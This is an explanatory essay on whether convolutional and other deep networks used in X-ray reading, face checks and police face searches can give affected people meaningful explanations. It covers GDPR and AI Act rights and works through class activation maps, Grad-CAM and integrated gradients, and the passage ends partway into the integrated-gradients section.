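# Whether convolutional and other deep neural networks can give meaningful explanations to the people they affect, and what standards could require

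## What a convolutional network computes, and what an affected person asks

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into a short list of numbers, usually one for each possible answer. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, then slides more filters across the results, repeating this through many layers. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts them over many thousands of labelled images until the network's outputs match the labels. These networks analyse medical scans and compare faces, and hospitals, employers and police forces act on the output. People affected by those actions sometimes want to know the reasons, and in some places the law entitles them to an answer.

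An *affected person* is someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system. The term excludes the radiologist or police officer who operates the system. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, and the *provider* is the one that develops it and puts it on the market.

### One X-ray, step by step

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network, to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. Its input is a greyscale image of 320 by 320 pixels, in effect a table of 102,400 brightness values.

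A filter, in the simplest case, is a 3×3 grid of weights. The network lays it over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each brightness value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the nine products. Suppose the filter has negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right, and the patch lies where dark lung meets bright rib (the numbers are invented):

| Patch | Filter | Products |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
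| 1  1  9 | −1  0  1 | −1  0  9 |
| 1  1  9 | −1  0  1 | −1  0  9 |
| 1  1  9 | −1  0  1 | −1  0  9 |

The products add up to 24. The same filter gives 0 over a patch of plain lung, where every value is 1. It gives −24 over an edge with the bright side on the left, but a fixed rule then replaces every negative number with zero. So this filter responds only to a vertical edge with the bright side on the right.

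Once the filter has visited every position, its results form a grid called the *feature map*, with high numbers wherever the image contains such an edge. A 3×3 filter fits into a 7×7 image in 5×5 positions (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025, *Image Classification with CNNs*), so the map is slightly smaller than the image unless engineers pad the border with zeros. The filter uses the same nine weights at every position. In the first layer of the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, sharing weights in this way reduced the adjustable numbers needed from about 105.7 million to 34,944, according to Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*.

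Each layer has many filters, which produce a stack of maps, and the next layer's filters run across the whole stack at once. A 3×3 filter over 20 maps therefore has 180 weights, and it can respond to combinations, such as one edge above another. According to Li and colleagues, first-layer filters mostly come to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Between layers, *pooling* steps shrink the maps by merging neighbouring values. DenseNet-121 finishes with 1,024 maps of 10×10 cells. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels in the X-ray, although its value also depends on surrounding pixels.

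After that, location drops out. The network averages each map into a single number and combines the 1,024 averages into a *class score* for each finding:

class score = constant + sum over all 1,024 maps of (weight × average of the map)

The network computes one such sum for each of the 14 findings, each with its own weights. A standard function converts each score into a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags the finding if that value exceeds a *threshold*.

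A network whose scores are informative can still make wrong decisions if its threshold was chosen at a different hospital. After training their network, Chapagai and colleagues set its thresholds using a separate batch of X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, choosing the points that best balanced false alarms against missed cases. They then applied the network and thresholds to X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Given one patient with fluid in the lungs and one without, the network still scored the patient with fluid higher about 83% of the time. But the share of patients with fluid that it flagged fell from 42% to under 1%, because the cut-off had been chosen elsewhere.

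Face recognition uses the same layers but a different last step. FaceNet, one of the networks in *A Comparative Transfer-Learning Study of CNN Backbones for Partial Face Recognition* (2026), was trained on about 3.3 million photographs of 9,131 people to give similar lists of numbers to two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists to pictures of different people. To check an identity, a system compares the list for a new photograph with the list for a stored one and checks whether their similarity passes a threshold. To search for an unknown person, it compares the new list with every list in a database and ranks the results.

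### Why publishing the weights would explain nothing

Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic and get the same score. If the model were a decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions, repeating its steps would explain the decision, because the path through the questions is a readable account of it. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) point out in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that examining a deep network in the same way yields no explanation. The first reason they give is size, since deep networks commonly have millions of parameters. VGG-16, another of the networks in the face recognition comparison, has 138 million.

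The size of a network is probably less of an obstacle than its lack of names for its numbers. A telephone directory is also long, but anyone can use it because its numbers are listed by name. The last step of the X-ray network is only a sum, so a hospital could tell a patient exactly how much each of the 1,024 maps contributed to her score. But if she learned that map 611 contributed the most, she would still need to know what map 611 responds to, and there may be no single answer.

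In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied a layer of ResNet-50, a popular network, in which feature map 1660 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as responding to several unrelated properties of the input. To rule out a visual feature shared by clocks and cauliflowers, Hesse and colleagues looked one layer back and found that substantially different maps fed map 1660 in the two cases. They then split map 1660 in two without altering the network's output. Across all the polysemantic maps they found in the layer, the new map for one concept responded to that concept at 114% of the original strength and to the other at −9%. Careful work can therefore undo some of the network's opacity,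 but this method handles only two concepts at a time and needs class labels to find them. It also does not address the converse problem, that one concept may be spread over many units. An appendix to *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) describes the combined result as a many-to-many mapping between features and neurons.

Renaming would also not give the patient a rule to read or challenge. An older program might have used a written rule, such as flagging the heart as enlarged if it is wider than half the chest. A patient could read that rule, dispute the measurement or ask who chose one half. DenseNet-121 has no such rule. Training adjusted its weights so that its scores fit the labels of 76,491 X-rays, and software had extracted those labels from radiologists' reports. Networks trained this way partly learn the quirks of a scanner or a hospital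 instead of the disease, and nobody can tell the two apart by looking at the weights. Chapagai and colleagues give the learning of such quirks as one reason why these networks often do worse elsewhere.

### Where these networks are in use

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Li and colleagues teach their students that transformers have taken over since 2021. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches. At each layer, it updates each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers for all the other patches.

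Transformers have not replaced convolutional networks of the U-Net type in clinical radiotherapy, where these networks remain the basis of the software that outlines organs and tumours, as Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026) report in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*. One reason is that transformers need more training images, and medical data is scarce. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia detection, cites several comparisons in which convolutional networks did better on small and medium-sized medical datasets. Among the 1,694 openly available radiology models that Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues (2026) catalogued in *OpenRad*, convolutional networks and transformers together were the most common designs. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) counted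 1,247 AI-enabled devices of all kinds on the US regulator's list in December 2025, 956 of them in radiology. New work on face recognition also includes both convolutional networks and transformer systems such as *FaceMoE* (2026).

The choice of architecture changes little for the affected person. Chapagai and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the same X-rays, and it also used 14 scores and 14 thresholds, with almost the same accuracy. Transformers have polysemantic units too. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) found neurons in a transformer-based vision model that respond to several visual concepts at once. It also noted that attention moves information between patches, so a number in a late layer may concern a different part of the image than the patch it belongs to.

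### Three people and four questions

A hospital's neural network flags a possible lesion on a patient's chest X-ray, and a radiologist reads the image with the flag visible. A delivery platform locks a courier out of its app because the selfie it requires at the start of his shift falls below the threshold for similarity to his stored photograph. A police force runs a still from a shop camera through a face search, a man's old photograph appears near the top of the results, and an officer brings him in as a suspect. In these three invented cases, theaffected person does not operate the system. Ras and colleagues call such people data subjects and expect them to care mostly about the ethical side of the outcome. That seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish between at least four things they may want to know.

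One question is what role the system played. It alone decided the courier's case. The network put the suspect on the list, but an officer arrested him. The patient may have a radiologist who would have spotted the lesion anyway. Human involvement does not by itself show how much influence the system had. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2021), in *What to explain when explaining is difficult?*, cite an employment service whose staff could override an automated classification of job seekers but did so in 0.58% of cases.

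Then there is the question of why the system gave this result, which is the one that most technical work on explanation addresses.

The patient also urgently needs to know whether the result is wrong, which is a separate question. At the two outside sites in the X-ray study, where panels of radiologists had agreed on the correct labels, between 47% and 63% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the site and the network. Explaining why the network flagged her image would not tell her whether hers was a false alarm, because a network's result can be right or wrong whether or not its reason is sensible. To find out, she needs a second reading or another scan, just as the suspect needs an alibi.

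Reasons do sometimes settle a complaint. Asghari and colleagues describe a Finnish man whom the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan because of a statistical score. The company at first denied that it owed him any reasons. It later emerged that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, lived in a town or spoken Swedish as his mother tongue, and in 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice as discrimination. The reasons were decisive because the complaint was about forbidden grounds. They help much less when the complaint is about a fact, such as whether the man in the shop was the suspect.

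Finally, all three will ask what they can do about it. The courier may want to know little more than whether another photograph in better light would work and whom to call if it does not.

For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited from a job agency and from an apartment complex where mostly retirees lived. Each participant heard about either an algorithm that predicts job prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for elderly people, asked a researcher questions about it, and decided whether to adopt it. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system's use, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The sample was small, and participants were judging a system in advance, not disputing a decision about themselves. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that worried people first ask how a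 system works.

### What counts as an explanation

Asghari and colleagues treat an *explanation* as an answer to a why-question, fitted to the person who asked it. It may concern one decision (a *local* explanation) or how the model behaves in general (a *global* one). *Explaining AI* (2022), a summary of the same work by HIIG, the Berlin internet institute that hosted it, suggests that a radiologist may need a global explanation and a patient a local one. This division is a little too neat, because the false-alarm rate describes the model as a whole and is especially useful to the patient.

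A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure that engineers apply after training to a network not designed to explain itself. For images, the usual example is a heat map, which is laid over the image to mark the regions said to have mattered. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what the network computed. Because the procedure is separate from the network, its output can be unfaithful even when it looks sensible. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that a heat map may cover a lesion merely because of the structure of the image, whatever evidence the network used.

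Faithfulness is not enough either. "The system flagged your X-ray because the score was above the threshold" is perfectly faithful and perfectly useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, supply the missing requirement. Start with all the functions that the network might be, given what the recipient already knows about it. Let P be those that give the observed output for this input, and let Q be the members of P for which the explanation would also hold. If Q is as large as P, the explanation has ruled nothing out. It is *informative* if, for a random sample S of other inputs, there is a positive probability that the functions in Q can produce fewer patterns of output on S than those in P:

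Pr( Q restricted to S ⊊ P restricted to S ) > 0

An informative explanation narrows down how the network behaves on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Günther and colleagues work with tabular data, such as the entries on a loan form, but the idea also applies to images. If the platform tells the courier that his face did not match closely enough, he learns only what the locked screen already showed him. He learns more if it tells him, truthfully, that the check fails whenever a helmet strap covers the chin, because he then knows that his next photograph will fail if the strap is in the way.

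## What the law entitles an affected person to be told

Whether the platform must tell the courier about the helmet strap depends mainly on two European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates what organisations do with personal data. Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the cases here, the controller is normally the deployer. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives some people a further right to an explanation from the deployer of certain systems. The two laws cover different decisions, and neither law covers some of the people affected.

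### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

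Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets anyone ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about them. The controller must also supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person, "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers.

The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, part of the preamble, but in neither article. The recital lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards a person should have. A recital can help a court interpret an article but does not create a right by itself, which left scholars plenty of room to disagree.

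Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi took the sceptical side in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that the legislators had kept explanation out of the binding text, and that Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to volunteer the same information, in the same words, around the time they obtain a person's data. There is usually no decision to explain at that point, so the wording could require only a general description of how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, for example to contest a decision. On their reading, the courier would get information about his own selfie, rather than the paragraph about face matching that every courier would get on the sceptical reading.

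In credit scoring, one company often computes the score and another refuses the loan. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. If that were right, an applicant would learn little from either company, since the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, even when that company makes the final decision.

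### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU settled most of the scholars' dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK had first gone to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency sent her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which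 was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused on the ground that the agency had already done enough.

The information the agency had given CK also appeared to be untrue. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not afford €10 a month.

CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

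- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the answers.

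Someone good with figures could use all this to recalculate a credit score, but the equivalent disclosures about the X-ray network would not make its score any easier to understand.

The Court of Justice compared translations of "meaningful", which is translated as "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese and "relevant" in Romanian, and decided that these senses complement each other. It took from Article 12 the requirement that the information be concise and easy to understand. It held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

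The judges drew on Recital 71 to reach this conclusion, which is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. Paragraphs 59 to 62 of the judgment set out what such an explanation needs to contain.

Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Disclosing the formula on the expert's list would therefore not have met the agency's duty. A deployer likewise does not meet its duty by handing over a network's weights or a diagram of its layers.

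Complexity does not excuse the controller either. The person must still be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how, so a platform cannot tell the courier only that nobody understands deep networks. The judges did not say what happens if nobody can produce an explanation that is both true and intelligible. The requirement seems to imply that a controller in that position may not leave significant decisions to the network alone, but that is a large inference.

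The judges also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, computer scientists' term for a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The judges had a credit score in mind, and CK's data included items such as age and address, so she could have learned that she would have got the contract at another address. The courier's data is a photograph, and telling him which pixels to change would not help. Someone has to translate the pixels into something like a chin strap or bad lighting.

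The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If the score that the agency showed CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the score behind the refusal. But the judgment gives her little means of checking that explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it. The Luxembourg judges replied that the general right of access lets her check her personal data, including the credit profile itself, but they did not require the agency to supply enough for her to test its account of the logic. Someone who receives a heat map from a hospital has similarly little means of checking it.

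### Who decides what is a trade secret

The judges rejected the agency's argument that protecting trade secrets always justifies withholding information. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business secret. The judges held that EU law precludes such a rule because the competing interests must be weighed in each case.

If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must hand the material to the data protection authority or the court rather than weigh the competing interests itself. The authority or court then decides how much the affected person may see. The disclosure may be partial, but the person should be told something.

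As a useful side effect, this procedure can put the formula, or in principle the network, before someone who can compare it with the explanation. Authorities may not have the expertise to do this. The Vienna court needed an expert for a credit score, and checking a heat map against a network the size of DenseNet-121 would be much harder.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

According to the official text of the AI Act in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must themselves consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

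Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, justice and access to essential services such as credit. It also lists critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic, but Article 86 does not cover that category.

Article 86 applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" an output, a wider category than the decisions "based solely on" automated processing that Article 22 covers. If a bank employee considers a score before refusing a loan, the refusal falls outside Article 22 but within Article 86. This wider coverage is the main thing the new right adds.

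The required content of the explanation also differs. The deployer must explain what part the system played in reaching the decision, and must also give the decision's "main elements". The role is the first thing that the patient, the courier and the suspect wanted to know, and a deployer can describe it without examining the network's internals. For example, it can say that the system ranked the candidates, and that a manager saw only the top ten and read those applications in full.

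The Act does not define the "main elements". They could be the deployer's own reasons, in which case an employer might mention the score, the cut-off and a gap in the applicant's work history. On a more demanding reading, they include whatever determined the score, because a decision that rests on a score has no other content. Recital 171 of the Act supports this reading to some extent, since it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But Article 86 has no equivalent of the GDPR's "logic involved", so a deployer that wanted to disclose as little as possible could argue for the first reading.

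EU or national law may also make exceptions to Article 86. The article applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, so for fully automated decisions the GDPR, as the judges interpreted it in CK's case, will usually take precedence.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed much of the AI Act. The amended *Article 113*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, keeps 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies, but delays Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of providers and deployers. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

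Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act, read literally, has given people this right since 2 August 2026. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III. The legislators set separate dates for some individual provisions, such as the new prohibitions in Article 5, and could have done the same for Article 86.

The opposite reading starts from the words "high-risk AI system". Article 6 classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, and it is in the postponed part. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the research and advocacy group Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), includes the classification rules among the postponed provisions. If no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, Article 86 is in force but applies to no system until then. One objection is that anyone can already look up whether Annex III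 lists a given use. The reason for the delay also has little to do with Article 86. It was mainly that the technical standards were late, according to the law firm Cooley, but an employer does not need a standard to say what part a system played in a rejection.

The literal reading seems better, but the point is unsettled, and a deployer that refuses an explanation before December 2027 has a respectable defence. The right is also hard to use in the meantime, because two supporting duties are postponed. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people that an Annex III system is involved in decisions about them, and Article 13 will require providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret the system's output. Until these articles apply, people may have a right to ask about a system that this Act does not yet require anyone to mention to them, and the deployer may not know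 the answer.

Article 86 may also not apply to some older systems. According to Cooley, high-risk systems that were on the market before the compliance date have a grace period until their design changes significantly. If that period covers the whole Act and not only Chapter III, many systems now in use could stay outside Article 86 for years.

### The patient, the courier and the suspect

The patient has the weakest claim to an explanation. Software that looks for lesions in X-rays is normally a medical device, and White & Case place AI in medical devices under Annex I. Article 86 covers only Annex III, so on its wording it does not help her, however much a wrong flag may harm her. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so someone to whom a network gives low priority in an emergency department may have a right to an explanation.

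The GDPR does not fill the gap if the radiologist really reads the image, because the patient's treatment then does not rest solely on automated processing. For human involvement to count, the guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. After the SCHUFA judgment, an output on which the human draws strongly may itself count as the decision. Article 22 does not apply if the radiologist often disagrees with the network, but it might if he confirms hundreds of flags a day with barely a glance. It might also apply to the employment service whose staff hardly ever overrode the automated classification.

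The patient can still ask for a copy of her personal data. The judges in CK's case treated the profile the agency had generated as personal data, and the same reasoning should cover the network's score and flag. She would not learn from the score and flag why the network flagged her, but another doctor could use them.

The courier is much better off under the GDPR. The app locked him out without human involvement, so the remaining question is whether the lockout affected him significantly. Losing his shifts would probably count, but a lockout that ended with his next selfie probably would not. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, mentions Uber drivers who used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated some of Uber's driver deactivations as automated decisions, after finding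 that human involvement in them had been little more than symbolic.

If Article 22 applies, the platform must explain to the courier how it reached the result. Telling him that it used his selfie and his stored photograph would identify the data but not explain the result. It would be more useful to tell him about the helmet strap, because changing that would have led to a different result.

Article 86 is less likely to help him, because Annex III excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. He could argue that this check also controls his access to work and so falls under Annex III's employment category, but that is uncertain. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, may help him more. It requires platforms to give written reasons when they restrict or suspend a worker's account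 with the help of an automated system, even if a human made the final decision.

The suspect, by contrast, cannot rely on the GDPR, because it does not govern police investigations. A separate directive does, and its right of access does not cover the logic involved in an automated decision. Even if the GDPR applied, Article 22 would not cover the case if an officer compared the faces and weighed other evidence before making an arrest.

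Article 86 fits the suspect's case better, because Annex III includes systems that identify people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. The search would remain high-risk even with an officer involved. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, summarises draft European Commission guidelines under which only the system's intended purpose matters, regardless of human involvement. A provider may exempt a system that merely prepares an assessment and poses no significant risk, but that would be hard to argue for a search that makes someone a suspect. The police would then have to tell him that they used a face search and what else led to his arrest.

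National law can restrict the right, however, most obviously in criminal investigations. He may also have to wait. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Cooley ties that date to the obligations in Chapter III, which would leave Article 86 unaffected, but a police force could well argue that the date applies to the whole Act.

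### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a second amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which would rewrite parts of the GDPR. It would replace the individual's right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. Controllers could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

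Governments were also wary. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, in which the member states negotiate, circulated a compromise. According to its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the text preserved Article 22 as both a prohibition with limited exemptions and an individual right. The point about contracts remained in a recital, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if full automation is not the only way to take it.

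The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has its own position, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its work because its largest group, the European People's Party, was split. As of early December 2026, the proposal is therefore not law, and Article 22 stands unchanged. National leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year, according to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but agreement on this one by then now looks very unlikely.

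If companies automated more decisions, Article 15(1)(h) would apply to more of them, so easier automation would not by itself weaken the right to an explanation. The proposal's less prominent change to Article 12(5) may be a greater threat. EDRi objects that controllers could refuse, delay or charge for access requests they consider abusive or unrelated to data protection. A courier who wants an explanation to help him get his job back might then have to show that his request was about data protection.

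### Two other approaches

American credit law is narrower than the GDPR but more definite. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The regulation expressly rules out telling the applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score, and the official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. An answer like the one CK got about "equal weighting" would fail this test because it names no reason for the refusal. However, the lender does not have to say what change would have reversed the decision, and the law does not cover medical or police decisions.

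South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is much broader. Under Article 3, affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result. The Act's list of high-impact uses includes medical devices and the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations, so it covers both the patient's situation and the suspect's. But Article 3 sets out general principles, and it is unclear how far an individual could enforce it in court. It also requires an explanation only as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The European judges made no such allowance when they held that complexity does not relieve a controller of its duty. A Korean hospital using a convolutional network could argue that the technology does not yet permit a clear explanation, and whether that is true depends on how good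 the available methods are.

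## The case for explaining a trained network afterwards

The most common methods compute an explanation after the network has produced its result. The case for them starts with the accurate networks that already exist. Hospitals and platforms have bought networks that were not designed to explain their results, and regulators have authorised many of the medical ones. Replacements would need to be trained, tested and approved. A post-hoc method doesn't change the network's weights, so a network that detects tumours remains just as accurate when explanations are added.

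Such a procedure can also explain each decision separately, as the judges in CK's case required. It usually produces a picture, which people can look at without any mathematics. Suppose the heat map on the patient's X-ray is brightest over the metal letter that a technician placed in the corner to mark her left side. She does not need to know what a feature map is to see that something has gone wrong. Some early evidence suggests that lay people can use such pictures. In experiments reported in *Grad-CAM* (2016), a short paper on the heat-map method of that name, untrained people could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by the networks' explanations, even when both gave the same answers.

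### A class activation map by hand

The simplest heat map needs nothing beyond the numbers that the X-ray network computes anyway. To get a class score, that network averages each feature map and then adds up the weighted averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that one can do the same sum in a different order: multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and leave the averaging until last. Just before the averaging, there is a grid with one number for each cell, which they called the *class activation map*:

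value in a cell = sum over all feature maps k of (weight k × value of map k in that cell)

Take a toy network with two feature maps of 2×2 cells, weights of 2 and −1, and no constant:

| | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Class activation map |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Top row | 4  0 | 0  0 | 8  0 |
| Bottom row | 0  0 | 0  2 | 0  −2 |

The top left cell of the class activation map is 2×4 − 1×0 = 8, and the bottom right cell is 2×0 − 1×2 = −2. The network itself averages first. Its averages are 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 2×1 − 1×0.5 = 1.5. The average of the class activation map is (8 − 2)/4, which is also 1.5. The two always agree in networks that end this way, because averaging before adding gives the same result as averaging afterwards:

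average of the class activation map = class score − constant

Zhou and colleagues tested whether such maps could find objects in photographs. They trained networks on the names of the objects but not their positions, then drew a box around the largest connected area where the map exceeded 20% of its highest value. With five guesses per photograph, their best network failed to name and box the object in 37.1% of test images. AlexNet, an older network trained on hand-drawn boxes, failed in 34.2%, and a newer network also trained on boxes failed in 26.7%. The maps also differed by class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was bright over the round upper part and the map for "palace" was bright over the flat lower part.

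For these networks, the heat map is exact. Apart from the division by the number of cells, each value is the amount that cell added to the score or subtracted from it. But the map is not independent evidence for the score, because it is the same score spread over the image. Chapagai and colleagues call it "a spatial rearrangement of the evidence". If the network has mistaken a fold of skin for a lesion, the score will be high and the map will be bright over the fold. A radiologist who is inclined to believe the flag and becomes more confident on seeing the bright patch has counted the same evidence twice.

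The map adds the location, which can expose a mistake such as reliance on the metal letter. It is much less useful when the location is plausible. Chapagai and colleagues found that wrong flags usually came with maps as anatomically plausible as those for correct flags.

The location is also less precise than it looks. DenseNet-121 has only 10×10 cells at this stage, and software stretches these 100 numbers smoothly over an image of 102,400 pixels. The neat outline the patient sees around the bright patch comes from the stretching.

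### What Grad-CAM leaves out

Many networks have further layers between the last feature maps and the class score, so they have no single weight for each map. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. The drop was largest for AlexNet, whose error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1% and fell to 44.9% only after they added two new layers. Having to alter and retrain a network removes the main attraction of explaining it afterwards.

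Grad-CAM removed the need for surgery. It replaces the missing weights with *gradients*. A gradient measures how much the class score would change, per unit, if one number inside the network changed very slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all the cells of a feature map and uses the result as the weight of that map:

weight k = average over all cells of (∂ class score / ∂ value of map k in that cell)

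heat map = positive part of [sum over all maps k of (weight k × map k)]

In the toy network, raising one cell of map 1 by 1 raises the map's average by 0.25 and the score by 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives map 1 a weight of 0.5, and it gives map 2 a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left cell and −0.5 in the bottom right, which is the class activation map divided by the number of cells. Grad-CAM then replaces the −0.5 with zero.

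That last step discards a lot of information. Suppose a second image produces the same feature map 1, but has a 12 instead of the 2 in feature map 2. Its class score is 2×1 − 1×3 = −1. The class activation map now has −12 in the bottom right, but the Grad-CAM map stays the same, with 2 in the top left and zero everywhere else. If the threshold is a score of 0, the system flags the first image and not the second, yet both people receive the same Grad-CAM map.

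Dropping the negative values matters most to someone whose score was too low, like the courier, who needs to see what pulled his similarity down. (A face-comparison network has no class scores, so engineers would have to take the gradient of the similarity instead.) The longer paper on the method, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), addresses this by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them. In the toy network, this version highlights only the bottom right cell. The paper calls the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing the highlighted content would make the network more confident. In the toy network, deleting the 2 does raise the score, from 1.5 to 2. But the map does not show whether the change would be large enough to reverse the decision. At best, it would mark the courier's chin strap without showing whether taking it off would get him back into the app.

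### Fading in the image and hiding parts of it

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can mislead when a score has levelled off. Suppose a score equals a pixel's brightness up to 1, then stays at 1 as the pixel gets brighter. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is 0 because a slight change makes no difference, even though the score would be 0 if the pixel were black.

*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by choosing a baseline image, often an all-black one, and fading gradually from the baseline to the real image. The method averages the gradient of each pixel along the way and multiplies it by the total change in that pixel:

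contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + t(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dt

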